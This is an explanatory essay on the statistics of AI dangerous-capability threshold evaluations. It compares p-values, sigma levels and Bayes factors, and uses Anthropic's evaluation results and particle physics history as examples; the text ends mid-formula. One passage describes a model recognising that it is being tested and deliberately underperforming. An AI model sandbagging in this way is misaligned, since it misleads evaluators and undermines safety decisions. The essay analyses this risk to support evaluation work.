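# Bayes factors versus p-values for deciding whether an AI model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold

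## What a threshold evaluation decides, and the two ways to weigh its evidence

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer plans to apply stronger protections to a model. Thresholds usually concern help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Before releasing a model, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, and uses the results to judge whether it has reached the threshold. Much of the evidence is a count of successes in a few dozen attempts, where an attempt is one run of the model on a task.

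Statisticians have two main tools for weighing such a count. A p-value measures how surprising the result would be if the model were no better than some stated level. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis about the model predicts the result than a rival hypothesis does. The two tools can lead to different decisions from the same count, most often when the count is small and people disagreed before testing about how capable the model was likely to be.

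### What crossing a threshold triggers

Developers set out their thresholds in documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), in which the industry body Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practices, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each names capabilities that would carry intolerable risk without safeguards. Some specify the safeguards required when a model crosses a threshold, while others call for a further assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

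Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a given capability level, the company would move it to a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. ASL-3, the level at issue in 2025, added tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers that block dangerous content. A wrong verdict therefore either leaves a dangerous model with weak safeguards or places unnecessary restrictions on a harmless one.

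Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 divides its evaluations by what they can establish. Most aimed to rule a capability out, meaning to show that the model has not crossed the threshold. Ruling a capability in, or showing that the model has crossed the threshold, takes consistent success on harder tests and typically a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people perform with the model than without it. Some tests had an inconclusive range. On one set of long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled the capability out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for more evaluation.

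Overall, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, but could not rule it out, so it released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Applying stronger safeguards because of doubt alone is a choice about the burden of proof, which developers must make themselves rather than derive from a statistic.

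### Why the counts are small, and how developers decide now

Quick automated tests can produce large samples, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they often give only partial insight into what a model can do. Long tasks and trials with human participants give better evidence, but they are slow, so they produce small samples. Each attempt at a task that would take an engineer hours yields one success or failure. Anthropic's 2025 weapons-planning trial used groups of 8 to 10 participants, who had up to two days each. Its set of hard software tasks had 42 problems.

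Waiting for a bigger sample can leave the results out of date. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it explained its rewrite of the policy that February. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

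The rewritten policy, version 3.0, moved the emphasis away from binary tests. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would use the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out" less and give more weight to an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, gives verdicts such as "very low but not negligible", which account for both the model's abilities and the safeguards around it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

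Anthropic has relied on judgment where tests left the answer unclear. Claude Mythos Preview scored so high on many of the most objective evaluations that Anthropic turned to performance trends, which it called noisy, and reports from its own staff, which it called subjective. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had passed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It applied the safeguards for that threshold anyway, as it had with earlier models. It judged that the same model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, citing weaknesses that included poor strategic judgment and errors that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains the same two verdicts.

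The statistics of small counts still matter, because an overall assessment draws on individual tests and someone has to decide how far each result should move it. That decision depends on how strong the evidence is, not just on which side of a line the result fell, as it would under a binary rule. P-values and Bayes factors differ in how they measure that strength.

### The running example: a data-deduplication task

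One evaluation from the 2025 system card is simple enough to use for the whole comparison. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a task in which a model must write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. The task is scored by F1, which combines the share of the program's matches that are correct with the share of real matches it finds. Anthropic counted an attempt as a success if it scored at least 80%. It set the threshold rate at 20%, and a success rate below that counts as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

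| Model | Attempts | Successes | Observed rate | Median F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29 | 8 | 27.6% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46 | 15 | 32.6% | 76.2% |

Anthropic used the deduplication task as a proxy for whether Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had reached a checkpoint, the ability to do, without help, a wide range of software-engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The company aimed to have met or nearly met the ASL-3 security standard by that point, and to have worked out better threat models for higher levels. A success rate under 20% on deduplication would have helped to rule out the checkpoint. Both models scored above 20%, and the company declared the evaluation saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out, but it did not conclude that the models had reached the checkpoint. On its other test for the same checkpoint, a set of 42 hard software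 problems, Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4, both short of the required half.

Newer models have since replaced both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, most recently those in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The counts are still useful because they are public, small and close to a stated cutoff. Three fewer successes would have put Sonnet 4 below 20%. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would, by chance, do at least as well as Sonnet 4 about one time in five, and at least as well as Opus 4 about three times in a hundred.

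### The p-value and the sigma level

As a toy example, suppose a model succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts at a task, and the threshold rate is again 20%.

The standard description of such a count is the binomial model. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, written θ, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on another. The probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is then

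P(k) = C(n, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed. For 5 successes in 10 attempts there are 252 ways. Here are the probabilities of each result for a model with a true success rate of 20% and for one with a rate of 50%.

| Successes in 10 attempts | If the true rate is 20% | If the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0.1% |
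| 1 | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 24.6% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 20.5% |
| 7 or more | 0.1% | 17.2% |

A null hypothesis is the claim that stands unless the data count strongly enough against it. Here, the null hypothesis is that the true rate is 20%. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. In this case that means 5 or more successes, and the bottom three rows of the 20% column add up to 3.3%. Many fields reject a null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, and by that convention we would conclude that this model's true rate is above the threshold.

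A sigma level expresses a p-value as a number of standard deviations on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Counting one tail of the curve, two sigma corresponds to a p-value of 2.3%, three sigma to about 0.13%, and five sigma to about 3 in 10 million. The toy result comes to 1.8 sigma. Particle physicists conventionally wait for five sigma before they claim a discovery. They use related methods to set exclusion limits, which state how large an effect could be without being detected. With ten attempts and a 20% null, only a perfect score reaches five sigma.

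### The likelihood ratio and the Bayes factor

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one exact hypothesis divided by their probability under another, so it uses a single row of the table, whereas the p-value uses a single column. In the row for 5 successes, 24.6% divided by 2.6% gives 9.3 (from the unrounded figures), so the result is about nine times as probable if the true rate is 50% as if it is 20%. The ratio leaves out results of 6 or 7 successes because they did not happen.

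The answer depends on the rival hypothesis. Against a rate of 90%, the same 5 successes favour the 20% hypothesis by about 18 to 1, because a model that good would rarely fail half its attempts. The p-value is 3.3% whichever rival is chosen, because its calculation doesn't use an alternative hypothesis.

Nobody knows the exact rate that a capable model would have, so a Bayes factor averages the likelihood over all the rates that a hypothesis allows. Suppose that "the model is above the threshold" means a true rate of 30%, 50% or 70%, each equally likely. These rates give 5 successes with probabilities of 10.3%, 24.6% and 10.3%, which average 15.1%. Dividing by the 2.6% for the null hypothesis gives a Bayes factor of 5.7. The weights given to the rates are called the within-hypothesis prior, and they affect the result. Spreading the weight evenly over every rate from 20% to 100% would lower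 the Bayes factor to 4.25.

The Bayes factor multiplies the prior odds, which express how much more probable one hypothesis was than the other before the data came in. The product is the posterior odds:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

An evaluator who started at even odds ends at 5.7 to 1, or an 85% probability that the model is above the threshold. A colleague who agrees on the strength of the evidence but started at a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, ends at 23%.

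### What a p-value is not

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 3.3% does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3.3% chance of being true.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 models have a true success rate of 20% and the other 50 have a true rate of 50%. Each model gets 10 attempts and is flagged if it succeeds at least 5 times. About 31 of the 950 weaker models (3.3%) are flagged by luck, along with about 31 of the 50 stronger ones. The null hypothesis is therefore true for half of the flagged models, although every one of them has a p-value of 3.3% or less. If the 1,000 models were split evenly between the two rates, only about 5% of the models flagged by the same test would be weak, because strong models would be more common to begin with.

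The p-value is still useful. A developer can use it to assess how often the rule would flag a model that is only at the threshold rate, without anyone having to agree on prior odds. Estimating the probability that this particular model is dangerous does require prior odds, and the people making the decision may hold very different ones.

### When a verdict is stable

Verdict stability is how rarely a decision changes when something that should matter little changes. Chance is one source of instability. If the evaluator reruns the toy evaluation on a model whose true success rate is 50%, the model reaches 5 successes only 62% of the time, so more than a third of reruns would return the opposite verdict. That 62% is the test's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists.

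Evaluators can also disagree over the prior. The two evaluators above reached 85% and 23% from the same 5 successes, and even with the prior odds fixed, changing the within-hypothesis prior can shift the Bayes factor. Neither kind of prior affects the p-value, though evaluators can similarly dispute the choice of null hypothesis and cutoff.

Finally, the analysis plan can vary. One team might stop after 10 attempts, another might continue because the result looks borderline, and a third might run twenty tasks and report the most striking one. These choices affect Bayes factors and p-values quite differently. Stability also has to be weighed against accuracy, since a developer could get perfectly stable verdicts by restricting every model regardless of the results.

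## Check what the counts represent before testing them

The calculations so far assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, that attempts are independent, and that the measured success rate reflects what the model can do. When an evaluation violates these assumptions, the p-value and the Bayes factor are both wrong, usually in the same direction, so switching from one to the other doesn't help. The evaluator has to account for the violation in the calculation or fix the evaluation.

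### Related attempts carry less information

Suppose an evaluator writes four chemistry scenarios with 25 versions of each, and runs the model once on every version. If the model can solve the chemistry problem behind a scenario, it will probably succeed on most of the 25 versions, so the later ones add little information. This overlap is usually measured by the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups (here, scenarios). It is 0 when grouping makes no difference and 1 when every attempt in a group has the same outcome.

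The design effect converts ρ into a loss of information. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the attempts were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For groups of equal size m,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

because each attempt shares its group with m − 1 others, and each of those adds ρ to the variance. If ρ is 0.1 in the chemistry example, with its groups of 25, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 100 attempts carry as much information as about 29 independent ones, and the error bars should be 1.8 times as wide.

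P-values and Bayes factors both overstate the evidence when correlated attempts are treated as independent. Suppose the model succeeds in 30 of the 100 attempts and the threshold rate is 20%. Treating the attempts as independent gives a p-value of 1.1% and a likelihood ratio of about 17 favouring a true rate of 30% over 20%. Adjusting for a design effect of 3.4 raises the p-value to roughly 10% and lowers the likelihood ratio to a little over 2.

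The value of ρ varies widely between evaluations. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI models mention particular people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Correlations are even higher when one model judges the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports values from 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, which made ten ratings of an item equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. More repeats would barely have helped, because the effective number of ratings per item cannot exceed 1/ρ.

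At the other extreme, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a large question-answering benchmark, and groups the questions by subject. The median ρ for the difference between two models was only 0.001. That would be negligible in groups of 25, but MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject, which gives a design effect of 1.86. Evaluators therefore need to estimate ρ for their own test rather than use a figure from another test.

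The right correction for the deduplication task depends on the question. If Anthropic only wants to know how often Claude Opus 4 succeeds at deduplication, 46 fresh attempts are a fair sample. But Anthropic used the task as a proxy for a wide range of software engineering, and for that purpose all 46 attempts belong to a single group. If ρ were 0.1, they would provide about as much information as one attempt at each of 8 different tasks, and further attempts at deduplication could never raise that number above 10. Estimating ρ requires results from several tasks.

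### Error bars that are too narrow

Evaluators often report a success rate with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole evaluation many times, 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate. The textbook formula is

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed rate and n the number of attempts. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. With a few dozen attempts the approximation can be poor.

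Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the intervals missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The formula also breaks down at the extremes. A model that fails every question gets an error bar of zero width, as if the result were certain. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

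Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true success rate compatible with the count, using the spread expected at each candidate rate rather than only at the observed rate. The Bayesian interval starts with every success rate equally likely, updates on the count, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage, but they consider it wider than necessary. Here is what each method gives for Opus 4's 15 successes in 46 attempts.

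| Method | 95% interval | Contains the 20% threshold rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 19.1% to 46.2% | Yes |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 19.5% to 48.0% | Yes |
| Wilson | 20.9% to 47.0% | No |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 20.9% to 47.1% | No |

The lower ends of the intervals differ by less than two percentage points, but they fall on opposite sides of the 20% threshold rate. If a developer checked only whether the interval excluded 20%, the conclusion would depend on the formula.

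None of these four intervals accounts for related attempts. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, the standard correction for clusters still missed its stated coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model worked at every sample size. The beta-binomial model gives each group its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate, and treats attempts within the group as independent at that rate. The same model can supply the probabilities for a p-value or a Bayes factor.

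*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that picks a method to suit the type of data and the sample size. For a single success rate, it uses the Wilson interval. For two models tested on the same questions, it uses the older Bonett–Price interval, which had better worst-case coverage in Arawjo's simulations than the Bayesian method Bowyer's group proposed for such comparisons. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give no interval for the ten attempts in the toy example. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, because they were overconfident in almost all cases below 100 items.

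Evalstats includes intervals for repeated attempts at the same tasks, but Arawjo leaves their validation to later work. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) addresses this case by fitting beta-binomial and similar models to a few attempts on each of many tasks. It estimates quantities such as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or that all k do. The chance of at least one success suits threshold evaluations, where a single success in several tries may be enough to cause harm. The paper's confidence intervals are asymptotic, so their accuracy is assured only as the sample grows, and a developer with five or six tasks should be cautious about them.

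### What the test fails to draw out, or scores wrongly

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through good prompts, suitable tools and enough computing time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule and how the evaluator chose the prompts, as well as on the model, so the rate can change even when the model doesn't.

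Suppose a capable model would succeed in 50% of attempts under good elicitation and a weaker one in 20%, and the evaluator sees 2 successes in 10. If the elicitation was good, this result favours the weaker model by about 7 to 1. But if the setup drew out only 60% of the successes that good elicitation would have, the rates to compare are 30% and 12%, and 2 successes in 10 are almost equally probable under both. If the null hypothesis is that the model is the capable one, the p-value (the chance of 2 or fewer successes) rises from 5.5% to 38%. Running more attempts with the same poor setup would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

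A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Kaur notes that if it uses one strategy for the whole test, this limits how much evidence all the attempts together can provide. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a capable model would recognise the test and imitate the weaker one perfectly throughout, any result is at least a tenth as probable from the capable model as from the weaker one. The likelihood ratio in favour of "weaker" therefore can't exceed 10, however many attempts the evaluator runs.

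Scoring can introduce a similar error, especially when another AI model marks the answers. Arawjo tested this with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six AI judges scored the essays, and their averaged scores had what researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement with human ratings. A standard test found a difference between topics in the judges' scores (p = 0.0002), but trained human raters' scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had favoured one topic and marked another down. Evalstats can correct for such bias if people score a random subset of the answers, and with 30 human-scored essays per topic it gave a p-value of 0.31.

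### Six sigma from a loose cable

Particle physicists call errors of this kind systematic. They shift every measurement in the same direction, so collecting more data doesn't average them out. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that subatomic particles called neutrinos had travelled the 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, faster than light. UPI (2012) gives their lead over light as about 60 nanoseconds. Dorigo (2016), in *Extraordinary Claims*, puts the significance at six sigma, a p-value of about one in a billion. A likelihood ratio from the same data could have been as high as 66 million to 1.

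OPERA's researchers asked other physicists to look for mistakes and repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of particles. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the repeat ruled out one possible source of error, but the anomaly remained. The repeat hadn't tested the connection of the optical cable that carried the time signal. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that this cable was badly connected, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. A clock that ran slightly fast had introduced a second error. With both corrected, the neutrinos' lead shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4, which is consistent with the speed of light.

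The cable had been loose from August 2008 until December 2011, so all 15,223 neutrino events in OPERA's analysis shared the fault. A neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, timed just seven neutrinos and found that they travelled at the speed of light. Because ICARUS used independent equipment, its seven events were better evidence of the neutrinos' speed than OPERA's thousands.

Dorigo notes that physicists keep their discovery threshold at five sigma partly to guard against systematic errors that nobody has modelled. OPERA's result passed that threshold anyway. A Bayes factor would have done better only if it had allowed for a fault. If physicists had assumed a 1% chance of a timing error that was as likely to produce the observed shift as faster-than-light neutrinos were, the Bayes factor for the new physics could not have exceeded 100. A factor of that size would have done little to overcome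 the very low prior odds that relativity is wrong.

### The Claude Mythos 5.1 assessment

Expert judgment is also a form of measurement. Anthropic relied mostly on red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous help, to conclude that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons.

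Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence in September 2026 agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but objected to how much depended on so few people. The number of experts matters more than the number of conversations they rate. If three experts each rated 20 conversations, and ratings by the same expert had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would make the 60 ratings worth fewer than 6 independent ones.

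The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in an automated test of modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens of text, which the reviewers estimated was between a tenth and a half of what the humans had. They asked Anthropic to raise the limit or show how the score changes with more computing. This would check elicitation directly, because if the score keeps rising with more computing, the test has not yet measured the model's full ability.

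Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version of the model to examine for some other risks, including autonomy. It disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological risks, so the public record contains no independent measurement like the one ICARUS provided.

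## Test the threshold with p-values and sigma levels

Suppose that Claude Sonnet 4's 29 deduplication attempts were independent, well elicited and correctly scored. An evaluator still has to choose a null hypothesis to calculate a p-value for the model's 8 successes. The null can be that the model has not crossed the threshold (its true success rate is below 20%) or that it has (its true rate is 20% or more). Both calculations use a rate of exactly 20%, the boundary between the two claims, but the first treats high success counts as extreme and the second treats low ones as extreme.

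| Model | Successes | p-value if the null is "not crossed" | p-value if the null is "crossed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 29 | 21% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 of 46 | 3.0% | 98.6% |

(Each pair adds up to more than 100% because both p-values include the observed count.)

Sonnet 4's result rejects neither null at the usual 5% cutoff, so the decision depends on which null the developer starts with. A developer who assumes that models are below the threshold until shown otherwise would keep the ordinary safeguards, while one who assumes the opposite would strengthen them. The same is true for any count from 2 to 9, because with 29 attempts, rejecting "not crossed" requires at least 10 successes and rejecting "crossed" requires at most 1.

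Opus 4's result rejects "not crossed" at the 5% level, with a significance of about 1.9 sigma. One fewer success would have raised the p-value to 6.2%.

### Where Anthropic put the burden of proof

Anthropic set the 20% threshold to rule out the checkpoint for two-to-eight-hour software tasks, so a model had to score below it to be cleared on this test. But the rule made no allowance for chance. Five successes in 29 attempts, or 17%, would have cleared Sonnet 4. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would get five or fewer successes 46% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would get five or fewer 9% of the time.

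On its 42 hard software problems Anthropic used the opposite default, and counted a model as short of the checkpoint until its average score passed 50%. Opus 4 solved 16.6. If the problems are a random sample of such work, each either solved or not, then 16 or 17 out of 42 has a p-value of 8% to 14% against a true rate of 50%. The shortfall was therefore not established at the 5% level either. (Anthropic averaged ten runs, which makes the score somewhat steadier than this calculation assumes.)

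Another evaluation in the same system card had too few respondents to reach significance at the 5% level, whatever they answered. Anthropic asked four of its researchers whether Opus 4 could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. To rule this out, fewer than half had to say yes, and their median estimate of the productivity boost had to be below threefold. All four said no. If half of all Anthropic's researchers would have said yes, four picked at random would all say no one time in 16, or 6.25%. A fifth "no" would have lowered that probability to 3.1%.

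A developer can also build the margin into the threshold. For a suite of AI research tasks, Anthropic chose a conservative threshold of 0.6 and felt confident in ruling out the more advanced research capability for models that scored below it. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365. Chance is less of a concern when scores are that far below the threshold, but both models did worse than their predecessor, and Anthropic suspected this was partly because the prompts had been tuned for the older model.

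A developer should choose its null hypothesis before seeing the count. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference review for particle physicists, describes a fault called flip-flopping, in which an experimenter looks at the data before deciding whether to report an upper limit or a two-sided range. The resulting intervals can contain the true value less often than they should. A developer who chooses the null after seeing the count has the same problem, because the stated 5% is no longer the error rate of the whole procedure.

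### Discovery and exclusion in particle physics

Particle physicists have tested both nulls for decades, and they hold them to very different standards. Lyons (2012) describes the procedure in *Discovery or fluke*. Physicists calculate one p-value for the hypothesis that known processes, called the background, explain the data, and another for the hypothesis that there is also a signal from something new. They claim a discovery if the p-value for "background only" reaches five sigma. They exclude the signal if the p-value for "background plus signal" falls below a separate level, commonly 5% according to the Particle Data Group. If neither p-value is low enough, the experiment has reached no decision.

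Both results on the deduplication task are "no decision" by these standards. Opus 4 would have needed 25 successes in 46 attempts for a discovery, and 4 or fewer for an exclusion.

The consequences of a mistake help explain the gap between the two standards. A false discovery contradicts a well-tested theory and leads other physicists to look for something that doesn't exist. A false exclusion usually rules out one possible value of one quantity, such as a particle's mass, and physicists can test that value again in a later experiment.

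### Where five sigma came from

Dorigo traces the five-sigma rule to a 1968 paper by Arthur Rosenfeld, a physicist at Berkeley. Physicists at the time searched for new particles by plotting the combined masses of particles from collisions and looking for bumps. Rosenfeld estimated that they calculated 35 million such combinations a year, enough for about 15,000 histograms. A typical histogram had 40 bins, and a bump could be one, two or three bins wide and start almost anywhere. A physicist who noticed one would often select the data in ways that made it sharper. Chance alone would yield many impressive bumps, and Rosenfeld's estimate of how many roughly matched the number of unconfirmed particles in the journals. He advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma. Experimenters could publish weaker results, but should treat them as a reason to repeat the experiment.

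Rosenfeld's colleague Gerry Lynch used a program called Game when a friend brought him a four-sigma peak. It generated 100 random histograms with no real peak and hid the friend's histogram among them. Lynch and the friend then asked other physicists to pick the most surprising plot, and the physicists often picked a fake.

The five-sigma rule took decades to become standard. In 1983 physicists at CERN announced the W boson from six events, and their paper included no statistical analysis. They knew in advance exactly what a W boson should look like, and they could show that nothing else was likely to produce those events. The top quark was the first particle physicists found by deliberately applying five sigma. In 1994 the CDF experiment near Chicago had an excess of events at 2.7 sigma and a separate mass peak at over three sigma, and called this "evidence". A year later, with three times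 the data, CDF and its rival DZERO both reached five sigma. Dorigo points out that the rule has no basis in the statistics literature, and that statisticians consider it as arbitrary as the 5% cutoff used in medicine.

Physicists adopted the five-sigma standard because they were running thousands of undirected searches. A developer who fixes one task and one threshold rate in advance is closer to the physicists who found the W boson than to the bump hunters Rosenfeld described. If the developer runs dozens of tasks, the results do need a correction for multiple testing, but the developer can match it to the number of tasks.

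### A bar that varies with the claim

Louis Lyons, who has advised large physics collaborations on statistics, argues in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ* (2013) that requiring the same sigma level for every discovery makes no sense. He suggests a level for each of 14 searches, based on how surprising the discovery would be, how much it would matter, how many places the physicists looked, and how vulnerable the measurement is to systematic error. Here are four of the 14 levels.

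| Search | Surprise | Impact | Suggested sigma level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | None | Low | 3 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | 5 |
| Supersymmetric particles | Yes | Very high | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | More than 8 |

OPERA's six sigma would not have met the last of these. Lyons offered the numbers to start a discussion, not as fixed rules. He argues that physicists should have accepted weaker evidence that top quarks could be produced singly, because the established theory already predicted it and its absence would have been the surprise. He also shows that a sigma level may mean little when systematic error dominates a result. If physicists have underestimated that error by a factor of two, five sigma is really 2.5, and the p-value is 20,000 times larger than they thought. He would rather they account for this in each analysis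 than raise the required sigma level for everyone.

A fixed sigma level also doesn't account for how well the rival hypothesis explains the data. Lyons gives an example with two runs of one experiment. In the first, known physics predicts 1 event, the new theory predicts 10, and the physicists see 10. This is a 5.2-sigma result, and the likelihood ratio strongly favours the new theory. The second run lasts ten times as long, so the predictions become 10 and 100, and the physicists see 31. This result is 5.3 sigma from known physics, so it would also count as a discovery if judged by sigma alone. But the likelihood ratio favours known physics by about 120 million to 1, because 31 is so far short of 100.

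A decade later, in *Five sigma revisited*, Lyons (2023) called it unreasonable to treat 5.1 sigma as a discovery but not 4.9 sigma. He suggested that physicists report the observed and expected p-values, how surprising the result is, and the likely systematic errors, and perhaps ask a group of respected colleagues to judge the hard cases. Anthropic moved in a similar direction in 2026, when it replaced pass marks with overall assessments of risk. Both approaches have the weakness that outsiders can't easily check how the judges weighed each item.

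### Which convention fits a safety decision

Lyons requires stronger evidence for discoveries with a larger impact. But for a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, a developer should need less evidence before adding safeguards as the potential harm grows.

*Is Particle Physics Bad Science* (2012) reproduces a letter about the Higgs boson that the statistician Anthony O'Hagan wrote at the prompting of his colleague Dennis Lindley. O'Hagan argued that five sigma makes sense only if the new particle was extremely improbable to begin with, or if announcing it wrongly would have dire consequences, and he thought neither was true of the Higgs. Wrongly claiming that a model has crossed a threshold is also unlikely to have dire consequences, because the unnecessary restrictions that follow cost money and inconvenience users but can be lifted. Dire consequences are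 much more likely if developers wrongly claim that a model has not crossed. This suggests that developers should reverse the physicists' convention, requiring strong evidence to rule a capability out and only modest evidence to treat it as present.

The table compares the rules for a model that gets 46 attempts, as Opus 4 did. It gives the chance that each rule would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, for four possible true success rates. The threshold is a 20% success rate, so ideally a rule would treat only one of the first two models in the table as having crossed it.

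| Rule | Successes needed to count as crossed | True rate 10% | True rate 20% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed unless ruled out at 5% | 5 | 49% | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Crossed if the observed rate is at least 20% | 10 | 1.4% | 44% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| Not crossed unless shown at 5% | 15 | Under 0.1% | 3.0% | 40% | 99% |
| Not crossed unless shown at three sigma | 19 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 7% | 91% |
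| Not crossed unless shown at five sigma | 25 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 33% |

Five sigma is too strict a standard for deciding when to add safeguards. If the threshold is a 20% success rate, a five-sigma test would miss a model that succeeds in half its attempts two times out of three. Even the standard 5% test, with "not crossed" as the null, would miss most models with a true success rate of 30%.

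The rule in the top row catches nearly all of these, but it also restricts about half of the models whose true rate is only 10%. A developer might reasonably object that this is too many. If stronger safeguards block legitimate biology research or delay useful products, the harm from false alarms adds up across releases. How far to shift the bar depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed detection, and neither the 5% convention nor five sigma is based on that comparison. More attempts would reduce both kinds of error.

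### CLs, a guard against excluding what a test could not see

A 5% test can exclude an effect even when the data contain hardly any information about it, and this flaw matters more once the burden of proof falls on showing that a capability is absent. Suppose a detector should record 3 background events on average, a hypothetical particle would add only 0.1, and the detector records none. Such counts follow the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of zero events is e^(−m) when the expected number is m. If the particle exists, that probability is e^(−3.1), or 4.5%, so a 5% test excludes the particle. But if the particle doesn't exist, the probability is e^(−3), or 5.0%, which is almost the same. The test excludes the particle because the background happened to be low.

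More generally, the Particle Data Group notes that a test at the 5% level will exclude a signal up to 5% of the time even when the signal would make no difference to the data. Read (2002), in *Presentation of Search Results*, compares such conclusions to throwing dice. He also points out that when the detector records nothing, an experiment with more background gets a stronger exclusion, which creates an incentive to run a worse experiment.

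Read's remedy, called CLs, grew out of an argument by another physicist, Zech. Suppose that the experiment records n events in total, some from background and perhaps some from the signal. The background can't have contributed more than n. The calculation should therefore include only those imaginary repetitions of the experiment in which the background contributes n or fewer events. The probability of a total of n or fewer, given that restriction, is

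P(total ≤ n, given background ≤ n) = P(total ≤ n) / P.

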